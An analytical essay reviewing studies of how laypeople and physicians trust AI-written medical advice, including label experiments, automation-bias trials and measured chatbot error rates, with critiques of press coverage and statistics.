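The mixed-effects models allow for random variation between questions, but they can't correct for one class having harder or more serious questions than another. For the comparison with doctors, the team could have avoided this problem by showing half of the participants the doctor's answer to each question and the other half GPT-3's, since it had both for all 150 questions. It used this design for the physicians who rated the answers blind. Comparing good and weak AI answers to the same question would have meant running GPT-3 several times.

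### Healthy strangers reading a single answer

The participants were younger than the people who need doctors most. In Experiment 2, 83 of the 96 were under 50, and only one was 65 or older. Nearly half had at least a bachelor's degree. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge the narrow age range and suspect that people who sign up for online studies are unusually comfortable with technology. Denecke and Gabarron found no significant link between age and trust, but they sought participants aged 18 to 65 and only 19 of their 115 were 55 or older, so their finding is weak evidence about older patients.

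The participants also had nothing at stake. Real patients know things that a stranger doesn't, such as which treatments have already failed, and might reject an answer that looks reasonable to everyone else. They would also have a stronger motive to read carefully. But a frightened patient may want to believe a reassuring answer. The study can't show which effect is stronger, and people may not do what they say they would.

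Each participant judged one answer to one question, but someone using a chatbot can mention another symptom or ask what would change the advice, and so may learn whether a debatable answer applies to them.

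## Does it matter whether people think the advice comes from a doctor or an AI?

In Experiment 2, participants gave GPT-3's good answers higher trust scores than the doctors' answers, but they didn't know who had written either. Saying that people trust AI over doctors implies that they knew which was which and chose the AI. DHInsights claimed in a headline that patients trust AI's advice more than doctors', though it explained in the article's first sentence that the reviewers didn't know the source.

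### Whose advice did participants imagine following?

The claim is even harder to defend because Shekar and colleagues placed the sentence "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question" before each of the questionnaire's three questions about what participants would do next.

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers 3.85, the figure the abstract's warning is based on, while imagining that their own doctor had just given them. The rating therefore shows how readily people follow mediocre advice from a doctor, but very little about whether they would follow a chatbot's.

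The sentence did not appear before the questions about validity, trust and completeness, so participants answering those questions could assume any author. They may well have assumed a human one. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. The members read replies to patients' messages with a note naming a human author, a note naming an AI, or no note. They were slightly less satisfied when the note named an AI, but about equally satisfied when it named a human and when there was no note. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless someone tells them otherwise.

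Experiment 1 points to more suspicion than that. When the MIT team asked outright who had written each answer, participants attributed about half of the answers in every class to an AI. But the question must have made them consider that possibility, and the team didn't ask it in Experiment 2.

### Experiment 3: the same answers under three labels

In Experiment 3, each of the 100 participants saw one statement at the start that attributed all the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The team assigned these statements at random, so people in the "doctor" group were still reading GPT-3's answers about two-thirds of the time. None of the answers came from a doctor assisted by AI.

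These are the average trust ratings, with the p-value for any difference among the labels:

| Real author | Label "doctor" | Label "AI" | Label "doctor assisted by AI" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 | 0.022 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 0.004 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 | 0.49 |

The labels made little difference to anything except trust. With eight questions and three classes of answer, the team ran 24 tests and found two significant effects, both in the table above. That many tests would produce about one false positive on average, and a strict correction for all 24 would raise the smaller p-value from 0.004 to 0.10. The effect on trust is probably real, though, because trust is the rating a label is most likely to affect and much larger experiments have found the same effect.

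The data don't establish the synergy that Shekar and colleagues see in these numbers, where a doctor's name raises trust only when the answer is also good. The "doctor" label did better than the "AI" label in all three rows, by 0.28, 0.45 and 0.16 points. In the preprint, the team analysed each row separately and reported no test of whether the three gaps differ. A simpler explanation is that a doctor's name raises trust a little in every row, and that the experiment, with only about 33 people per label, was too small to detect this for the weaker answers.

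Participants were about equally willing to follow the low-accuracy answers whether these were labelled "doctor" (3.69), "AI" (3.69) or "doctor assisted by AI" (3.83; p = 0.61). This may not mean that people would follow an AI's advice as readily as a doctor's, because participants in this experiment too were told to imagine asking "your doctor". Picturing their own doctor giving the answers may have cancelled the effect of having just read that an AI wrote them.

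The table also compares doctors' answers under a doctor's name with AI answers under an AI's name, which is the comparison needed to support the headlines. The doctors' answers scored 4.15 for trust. GPT-3's good answers scored 4.10 and its weaker ones 3.93, or 4.03 when combined in the proportions GPT-3 produced, so the AI no longer led on trust. It still led on validity. Participants accepted 95% of its good answers and 88% of its weaker ones as valid, against 86% of the doctors'. These differences are small, and the team didn't test them. But nothing in the study shows that people who know the source trust an AI more than a doctor.

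### Larger experiments on the label

To isolate the effect of the label, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) kept the medical advice identical and changed only its stated author. Their paper, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, published in Nature Medicine, reports two experiments with 2,280 people in total. Participants read four short exchanges, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. The researchers had drafted the advice with ChatGPT, and a physician had edited it and checked its accuracy. Some participants read that a physician had written it, some that an AI had, and some that the two had worked together.

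People who saw the AI label rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic than people who saw the doctor label did, by a little under 0.3 standard deviations in the first experiment. They found it just as easy to understand. In the second experiment, on a sample representative of the UK population, they were also less willing to follow the advice. People rated advice labeled as the joint work of a doctor and an AI no more reliable or empathetic than advice labeled as AI.

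The AI label lowered ratings of the advice but did not detectably reduce interest in the service that had supposedly produced it. At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to that service. About 19% did so under the human label, 19% under the AI label and 23% under the joint label, with no significant differences. Saving a link was free and committed participants to nothing, so it may only measure curiosity.

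Later work has mostly confirmed that people rate advice lower when they think it comes from an AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, told 1,502 US adults that some advice came from a human nurse, from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or from ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not make its advice more credible than ChatGPT's.

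The exception in that experiment was people sceptical of medicine, who agreed, for example, that they understand their health better than most doctors do. The more sceptical they were, the more competent they judged the AI nurse to be, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.18) and there was none for ChatGPT. These people may be the most likely to consult an AI instead of a clinician, so an average for the whole public could understate how much those who rely on AI trust it.

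Using AI can also lower people's trust in a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults judged a physician who used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or whose description didn't mention AI. Trust was 3.88 when the description didn't mention AI and between 3.61 and 3.66 when it did. Participants were also less willing to book an appointment with a physician who used AI. Using AI for administration lowered trust about as much as using it for treatment. The wider evidence is less consistent. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites some experiments in which people accepted a doctor's decision equally well with and without AI support, and others in which they did not.

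All these penalties are modest, and they may be smaller in everyday life. Reis and colleagues (in their second experiment) and Landrum and colleagues excluded anyone who couldn't say who the stated author was, but people reading advice on a phone may not notice who wrote it.

### The text or the name?

A few experiments have varied the real author and the stated author separately, so their effects can be compared. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* did this with physicians' and ChatGPT's replies from Reddit's AskDocs forum, and Cavalier and colleagues did it with replies to patients' messages. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used health information written by professionals or by GPT-4.

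| Experiment | Participants | Rating (1 to 5) | Lead of AI text over human text | Lead of human label over AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* | 1,454 | Trust | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Cavalier and colleagues | 1,455 | Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Sun and colleagues | 142 | Trust | 0.08 | 0.22 |

People preferred the AI's text and the human's name in all three experiments. Which preference was stronger depended on the human-written text used for comparison. The physicians on Reddit were volunteers, and research assistants who didn't know who had written the posts rated theirs 2.42 out of 3 for seeming hurried, against 1.11 for the chatbot's. The Duke physicians wrote as they normally would to patients, and the AI's replies tended to be longer and more detailed. Sun and colleagues told GPT-4 to keep to about the same length as the professional's text,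 and in their experiment the AI's lead was only 0.08. They report that lead as significant (p = 0.024), but a gap that small is fragile with about 70 readers per group.

When the labels are truthful, the source that scores higher varies between experiments. On Reddit, ChatGPT under its own name still scored higher than physicians under theirs, by 3.58 to 3.12. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the professionals scored higher, by 4.01 to 3.87. Whether people trust AI more than doctors depends on which texts they compare, and AI tends to score higher when the doctor wrote in a hurry.

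People also don't always choose the author whose text they prefer, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports. Cavalier and colleagues found something similar when they asked patients to rank five ways of disclosing that an AI had helped with a message. The most popular disclosure named the doctor as the writer and mentioned "automated tools" only as support.

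### When the AI gives a second opinion

An AI can also affect trust in a doctor without replacing one. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 135 US adults an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", an LLM that played a human doctor. According to *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), an article from Penn State's news service, Dr. Alex talked through the participant's daily worries and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour). Dr. Alex then offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

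When CareBot agreed with the doctor, participants found the recommendation more credible. When it disagreed, they thought the medical question was less certain, which lowered their trust in the doctor. The effect on uncertainty was strongest among people who believe that machines are more accurate and objective than humans. The disagreement lowered trust even though the researchers had set it up for the experiment and it was no evidence that the therapy was wrong for the person.

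Tutella writes that participants in the experiment thought the doctor lazier when the AI disagreed, but Chen and colleagues report in their abstract, which is the more reliable source, that this happened when the AI agreed. Perhaps when a doctor consults an AI and their answers match, the doctor seems to have left the work to the AI.

No human doctor took part, and the effects depended on how human Dr. Alex seemed, so the result may not carry over to a doctor whom a patient has known for years. A more reassuring survey, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, found that people who had consulted an AI about their own health tended to trust their physicians more if the AI had agreed with them. Disagreement was uncommon. When it happened, most people asked the doctor to explain or went to another doctor, and few sided with the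 AI. These findings are self-reported, though, and people who already trusted their physician may have been more likely to notice agreement.

### Why a doctor's name doesn't reveal the errors

People can like an AI's text, want a doctor's name on it and still miss its mistakes, because the three judgements depend on different things. Anyone can see whether a reply is clear, warm and thorough. A doctor's name adds a reason to believe it. One participant in the study by Sun and colleagues trusted professionals more because they had learned facts in school, while an AI had learned partly from unreliable websites. Readers need medical knowledge to spot an error, and neither good writing nor a doctor's name gives them that knowledge.

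Readers without that knowledge judge advice by whether it sounds right. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others got advice that was equally accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated the surprising advice as less credible, by 0.20 points for a question about diet and 0.48 for the one about chest discomfort. The gap was about the same regardless of who was named as the author. People would presumably also find a false answer more credible if it matched what they expected.

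Experiment 3 gives no sign that an AI label has the useful effect of making people read more critically, so that they mark down bad answers more than good ones. Participants who saw the "AI" label trusted the good answers 0.17 points more than the weaker ones, while those who saw the "doctor" label trusted them 0.46 points more. The signal detection calculation, applied to their validity ratings, gives a sensitivity of about 0.5 under the "AI" label and 0.7 under "doctor". These differences could easily be chance, but if anything, the "AI" label lowered trust in the good answers more than in the weaker ones.

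Better evidence is hard to find, because most researchers who study labels first remove errors from the advice. Reis and colleagues and Cavalier and colleagues used advice that physicians had checked, and Sun and colleagues screened theirs for harmful content. Their experiments can show that an AI label lowers trust in sound advice, but not how it affects trust in bad advice.

In Experiment 3, the Reddit experiment and the experiment by Sun and colleagues, participants gave the highest trust ratings to AI-written text under a doctor's or professional's name. Hospital patients now receive much the same thing when a doctor sends them a reply drafted by an AI. The doctor's name is a good reason to trust the reply if the doctor has read the draft carefully, but the patient can't tell whether that happened.

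## Do medical experts overtrust AI advice too?

A doctor's name on an AI-written reply protects the patient only if the doctor catches the AI's mistakes. In the MIT study, physicians never rated GPT-3's answers above doctors' answers on average, and those who knew which answers were GPT-3's rated them clearly lower. The study therefore doesn't support the January reports, which said that medical experts also rate AI's advice above doctors' advice. Later experiments give more reason to worry, because physicians in them often followed incorrect AI advice, sometimes with the evidence against it on the screen.

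### How nine physicians rated the answers

Shekar and colleagues ran the side study as a preliminary check on whether physicians would judge the answers as the public had. Three of the original four physicians rated all 300 answers knowing who or what wrote each one, and six others from the same two universities rated answers blind. Three of the six read a doctor's answer to 75 of the questions and GPT-3's answer to the other 75, and the other three read the reverse, so nobody in the blind group saw two answers to the same question.

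Every answer therefore had three marks on each scale from physicians who knew the source, and three from physicians who didn't. These are the average totals, which can run from 3 to 9:

| Scale | GPT-3, source hidden | Doctor, source hidden | p | GPT-3, source known | Doctor, source known | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.11 | 8.24 | 0.23 | 7.00 | 8.12 | <0.001 |
| Completeness | 7.23 | 7.43 | 0.27 | 6.29 | 7.29 | <0.001 |
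| Strength of the claim | 7.65 | 7.73 | 0.57 | 7.13 | 7.60 | 0.003 |

GPT-3's answers scored lower than the doctors' in all six comparisons. Physicians who didn't know the source of the answers rated the two about equally accurate. They scored the doctors' answers 0.13 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.35, which is consistent with a very small lead for GPT-3 but not with a real preference for it. Physicians who knew the source scored GPT-3's answers more than a point lower than the doctors'.

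The abstract nevertheless reports that both experts and nonexperts found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors' answers. This is wrong for the experts, who on average rated the doctors' answers higher on both accuracy and completeness, the scale that corresponds to thoroughness. The same sentence reports that both groups valued a doctor's involvement, but the physicians' form had no question about that.

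Another sentence in the abstract is correct but easy to misread. According to the abstract, experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source, meaning higher than other physicians who knew the source rated the same answers. A reader who takes "higher" to mean "higher than the doctors' answers" will come to the same conclusion as the January story. In the preprint's main text, the team correctly describes a bias "against AI-generated responses".

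The press had little reason to doubt the abstract. Hedrih repeated a sentence from it in PsyPost and linked the claim to the study's raters, whose ratings contradict it.

The other reported claim, that experts would follow the AI's advice, has even less evidence. Nobody in the side study asked the physicians whether they trusted an answer, would act on it themselves or would let a patient act on it. Without any measure of what physicians would do, the study can't show that they rely too much on AI.

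### Too suspicious, or not suspicious enough?

Knowing the source seems to have changed how physicians rated only GPT-3's answers. Both groups of physicians gave the doctors' answers nearly the same accuracy score (8.24 and 8.12), but GPT-3's score fell from 8.11 to 7.00 when physicians knew the source. For accuracy (p < 0.001) and completeness (p = 0.001), the gap between GPT-3 and the doctors depended on whether the physicians knew the source. The result for strength was inconclusive (p = 0.08).

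Shekar and colleagues interpret this as bias, and they may be right. The physicians who knew the source had agreed to help with the "validation" of AI-generated responses, in the words of their instructions, so they began by looking for an AI's mistakes. They saw the doctors' answers only afterwards. Reis and colleagues found that laypeople also rate identical advice lower when it is labeled as coming from AI. The strength ratings fit this interpretation too, though only weakly. Physicians who knew that GPT-3 had written the answers found them less definite than the blind physicians did, although how definite a sentence sounds shouldn't depend on who wrote it.

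It is also possible that the blinded physicians were too generous. GPT-3's statement that lung reduction surgery might improve a case of air trapped under the skin is easy to miss among 150 short answers. Someone who knows that an AI wrote it has a reason to check whether the operation is relevant to the condition. If so, knowing the source made the physicians better judges, and the blinded ones overtrusted GPT-3 in the sense that they missed its errors, though they might have missed a doctor's errors just as easily.

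The ratings don't show which group was right, because the study has no measure of accuracy apart from the physicians' own ratings. To find out, someone would have to check against clinical guidelines the answers on which the two groups disagreed. The original four physicians received a $100 gift card for rating 150 questions and answers on four scales, so they probably didn't look much up.

A more basic weakness of the comparison is that different people did the two ratings. GPT-3's drop of 1.11 points, spread over three marks, amounts to one physician in three choosing "maybe" instead of "yes" for each answer. A single strict rater could have produced nearly all of the drop. The tiny p-values don't rule this out, because the team's tests treat the 150 answers as the sample. The results suggest that the gap would reappear with 150 other questions, but they can't show that it would with three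 other physicians.

The same three physicians rated the doctors' answers about as highly as the blind group did, which counts against this explanation because it shows they weren't strict about everything. But one of them may have disliked something about GPT-3's style, such as its hedging, and would have marked it down with or without a label. The team could have avoided this problem by having each physician rate some answers with the source and some without. Each physician's individual marks would also help show whether one person was responsible for the lower ratings.

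### What if the blind physicians had sorted the answers?

The doubt about these ratings also applies to the main experiments. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers to sort them into high and low accuracy, and three of the four are the strict raters in the table.

If four physicians had all marked like the three strict ones, the average GPT-3 answer would have scored 9.3 out of 12, just under the cutoff of 10 for high accuracy. It would have scored 10.8 if they had marked like the blind group. The averages don't show how many individual answers would have changed class, but it could have been many, since 53 of the 150 were in the medium band.

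Like the blinded physicians, the participants in Experiment 2 read the answers without knowing the source. The paper's title treats their trust in the low-accuracy answers as a mistake. If the blinded physicians' ratings are correct, many of these answers were acceptable, and trusting them was less of a mistake. If the stricter ratings are correct, the participants missed errors that physicians who hadn't been told to expect an AI also missed. "Overtrust" would still be a fair word for that, but it wouldn't be limited to people without medical training.

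Shekar and colleagues have blind ratings for all 150 of GPT-3's answers. They could use those ratings instead to sort the 60 answers that the public saw, and check whether people still trusted the weaker answers about as much as the better ones.

The side study is mildly reassuring about doctors who supervise an AI. The physicians were stricter when they knew an AI had written the text, and a doctor who checks a draft from the hospital's software knows that too. But a doctor who distrusts good drafts will waste time rewriting them, and Shekar and colleagues warn about bias in both directions.

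### Do physicians treat an AI's advice like a colleague's?

Grading a stranger's answer on a spreadsheet is very different from using advice to treat a patient. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), the American Medical Association questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February and found that over 80% used AI in their work, double the share in 2023. Most of this use is for documentation and summaries, where a mistake may do less damage than in a diagnosis. But nearly 40% used AI to summarize research and standards of care, which can directly affect the care a patient receives.

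A randomised study of internal medicine faculty comes closer to the reported claim than anything in the MIT paper. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October article on the science news site Bioengineer.org, the physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whatever source they believed it came from.

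These physicians showed no sign of the suspicion seen in the MIT side study. Attitudes may have changed since 2023, when the model tested was GPT-3 and few doctors had worked with an LLM. The tasks also differed, with one group looking for faults in finished answers while the other decided whether to use advice.

The study supports the claim that doctors trust AI as much as human specialists, but not that they trust it more or too much. Equal trust is overtrust only if the AI's advice is worse than the specialist's, and comparing doctors' trust in the two sources can't show whether it was. To find out whether physicians overrely on AI, researchers have to give them wrong advice.

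### What happens when the AI's diagnosis is wrong?

Between June and August 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan for automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion against other available evidence. All 44 physicians in their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the usual reference sources and, if they wanted them, recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

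Half of the physicians received GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, which the researchers treated as free of errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six cases. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these cases. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies in her blood associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. To support this diagnosis, it cited results from an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received.

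Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. Participants given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants given the flawed advice ranked the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the accurate-advice group.

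These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the first group's recommendations were right. Suppose that this group did as well as the other one on the three unaltered cases. Its members must then have named the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered ones:

2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7

That is a drop of almost 30 points, although on this estimate the physicians still got most of the altered cases right. Participants could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, the drop among them would be closer to 40 points.

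How much of this is automation bias is less certain than the trial's title suggests, because every participant could use the AI and the trial didn't measure how well these physicians would have done alone. Some may have been unable to diagnose a case by themselves, so accurate advice would have helped them and wrong advice would not. The difference between the groups includes this lost help as well as the cases in which a physician would have been right without the AI's wrong advice. Bihorac also points out that everybody took the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped. The trial does show that physicians could still be misled after 20 hours of training.

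An older experiment includes the missing baseline, clinicians' accuracy without AI. Bihorac reports that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) had 457 US clinicians assess cases of acute respiratory failure, first unaided and then with an AI's predictions. When the predictions were systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided accuracy. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on did little to reduce the drop. That AI was not an LLM, but the result shows that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice.

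Experience reduces overtrust to some extent. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

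| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the beginners, but they still misgraded over half of the mammograms.

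As in Pakistan, some of this drop comes from losing the help of correct advice. The error rates are also unrealistically high, since few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, let alone half. Even so, the experiments may not exaggerate how readily doctors accept a single error. Frequent errors may put people on their guard, and a doctor whose software has been right for months might check it less. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

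### Can physicians learn from their patients that the AI is wrong?

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested physicians who were shown the results of following the AI. This made errors easier to recognise in one respect than in a written case, where a physician has to rely on medical knowledge. The researchers recruited participants through the website Prolific, as the MIT team had, and accepted only those who said they worked as doctors. After exclusions, the first experiment had 105 participants, with an average of 13 years of professional experience, and the second had 118, with an average of 11 years.

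The physicians saw 60 imaginary patients with the fictitious "Lyndsay syndrome" and decided whether to give each one a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physicians saw each patient's classification before deciding and learned afterwards whether the patient had recovered. The classification was useless in both experiments, because the drug worked equally well for both groups of patients in the first and did nothing for either group in the second.

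At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective). Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
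| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the AI's classification in both experiments and still believed in it at the end. Vinas and colleagues asked about this directly in the first experiment, and after 60 patients the physicians rated its reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. Their general opinion of AI had no significant effect on which patients they treated.

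By following the classification, the physicians also hid the evidence against it. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. Because the drug worked, about 19 patients recovered in the first group and only 14 in the second. The classification looked correct, but only because the physicians had treated more of the first group. To see that it was wrong, they had to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

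The harm to real patients would have been considerable. The average physician withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the "lowly sensitive" patients, and half of those 13 didn't recover but would have with the drug.

In the second experiment, the physicians also came to believe that a useless drug worked. Their ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have judged the drug by its apparent successes and ignored how the untreated patients did. This would be a common error in causal reasoning, which people also make without AI. The classification made it worse by leading physicians to give the drug more often to one group. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also thought the drug worked better for that group.

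Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible. Doctors learn to follow established classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told these doctors that the system was experimental. A few dozen patients also provide little evidence. In the first experiment, the average physician left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to estimate how such patients do without the drug.

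This defence works better for the treatment decisions than for the final ratings, in which physicians judged what the drug had done. It also fails for the "lowly sensitive" patients in the second experiment. The average physician treated 11 of these patients and left 19 untreated, and both groups recovered at the same rate. Chance could have misled individual physicians, but it can't explain an average rating of 47 for a drug that did nothing.

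The experiments are weaker evidence about AI specifically, because they didn't include a group that received the same classification from a human expert or a group that received no classification. In an earlier version with anonymous internet users, Vinas and colleagues hadn't presented the classification as an AI's, and people followed it in much the same way. So physicians may defer to any official-looking label. The similar results also suggest that a medical qualification gave little protection in this task, although the physicians couldn't use most of what they knew. The disease was invented, and the patients had no histories, symptoms or test results that could have made a doctor doubt the label.

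## How often are the chatbots of 2026 wrong about health?

Deferring to an AI does little damage if the AI is nearly always right. Results published in 2026 seem to conflict on how often chatbots are right. Researchers found fault with half the answers in a test of five chatbots, and with over 80% of the answers to one type of question in a test of 21 models. In a test on breathing problems, fewer than 5% of ChatGPT's answers recommended care that was not urgent enough. Most of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers asked and how they marked the answers. Recent models seem to make few mistakes on familiar, plainly worded questions, but they can fail badly when the urgency of a case depends on how an illness is developing.

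### Does a result from GPT-3 apply to newer models?

Shekar and colleagues expected their findings to hold for newer models, which can still produce misinformation, and thought the problem might even grow. Readers are presumably no better at judging a newer model's medical answers than an older one's. Neither argument depends on how often the newer model is wrong.

Whether people overtrust a model depends on its error rate. In Experiment 2, participants accepted 95% of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers as valid and 87% of its low-accuracy ones. At those rates, they would have accepted 91% of all the answers GPT-3 wrote for the study, although physicians rated only 56% of them high-accuracy. If 95% of a model's answers were high-accuracy, the same people would accept 94.6% of its answers overall. Their trust would then match the model's performance almost exactly, although they would be no better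 at telling good answers from weak ones.

This is a strong reason to measure the accuracy of the chatbots of 2026 before applying the paper's title to them. But it is little help to people who receive one of the remaining weak answers, because readers would still accept 87% of those.

### How many weak answers do readers filter out?

The same two rates show how far readers' judgement protects them. Let *w* be the share of a model's answers that are weak. Among the answers that readers accept, the weak share is

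0.87*w* / (0.87*w* + 0.95(1 − *w*))

The middle column of the table gives the results. The last column shows the same calculation for the people in Denecke and Gabarron's experiment, who accepted 75% of accurate answers and 23% of inaccurate ones.

| Weak share of all answers | Weak share of accepted answers, MIT participants | Weak share of accepted answers, Denecke and Gabarron's participants |
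|---|---|---|
| 44% | 42% | 19% |
| 20% | 19% | 7% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

At the rates in the MIT study, readers' judgement lowers the share of weak answers only from 44% to 42%. A model that gave 5% weak answers would help readers far more than their own judgement does, though they would still fail to spot nearly all of its weak answers. Even a low error rate can produce many wrong answers. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information. If each of them asked one question and 1% of the answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give more than 400,000 wrong answers a day.

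The last column is more encouraging. Denecke and Gabarron's participants would filter out 77% of a model's weak answers, but would also fail to accept a quarter of the good ones. The errors they saw were more obvious than most of GPT-3's, so which column fits a new model better depends on what kind of mistakes it still makes, as well as how many.

People might also become less careful as errors become rarer. With the MIT rates this would hardly matter, because accepting everything would raise the weak share only from 4.6% to 5%. It would matter more for readers as careful as Denecke and Gabarron's, whose weak share would triple if they accepted everything.

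### Questions designed to mislead the chatbot

Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and his colleagues reported in BMJ Open in April 2026 that half of the chatbot answers they studied were faulty. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, they tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. Each chatbot answered ten questions on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026).

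The team chose subjects on which misinformation is common and wrote the questions to push the models towards it. Cha's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope* gives the example of asking how much raw milk to drink for health benefits. The question assumes that raw milk is healthy, so a chatbot that simply suggests an amount is already wrong. Some people do ask such questions, and they may be the ones who most need correcting. But the test can't show how often chatbots fail on an average health question, and Tiller and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the problem.

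Their definition of "problematic" was also broad, covering any answer that could plausibly lead a layperson to a potentially ineffective treatment, or to harm, if they followed it without professional guidance. The experts scored completeness as well as accuracy, and looked for false balance, where a chatbot presents a scientific consensus as one side of a debate. One in five of all the answers was highly problematic, which is about two in five of the problematic ones. Cha mistakenly applies the one-in-five figure to the wrong answers alone, writing that Tiller considered that share of them dangerous.

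The form of the question mattered too. Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list. The other nine were to closed questions, which asked the chatbot to choose from set responses. A list of treatments gives a chatbot several chances to include a bad one, but patients are likely to ask for such lists.

A much older model did far better on plainer questions. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, published in 2023, tested ChatGPT on 13 questions from a US National Cancer Institute web page about common cancer myths. Experts who didn't know the source of each answer rated 96.9% of ChatGPT's answers and all of the institute's as accurate. The task was easy for ChatGPT, since the institute's answers were public and may have been in its training data. Because the questions differed so much, the two results don't show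 that chatbots became worse between 2023 and 2025.

Chatbots also give poor answers to ordinary questions. Draelos and colleagues tested four chatbots on questions in which patients asked for medical advice. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites their results, reporting that between 21.6% (Claude) and 43.2% (Llama) of the answers were problematic. Unsafe answers were much less common, at 5% for Claude and 13% for both GPT-4o and Llama. A writer could therefore report an error rate of 43% or 5% from the same test, depending on the chatbot and on whether they count every flawed answer or only the unsafe ones.

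### When a nearly right answer counts as a failure

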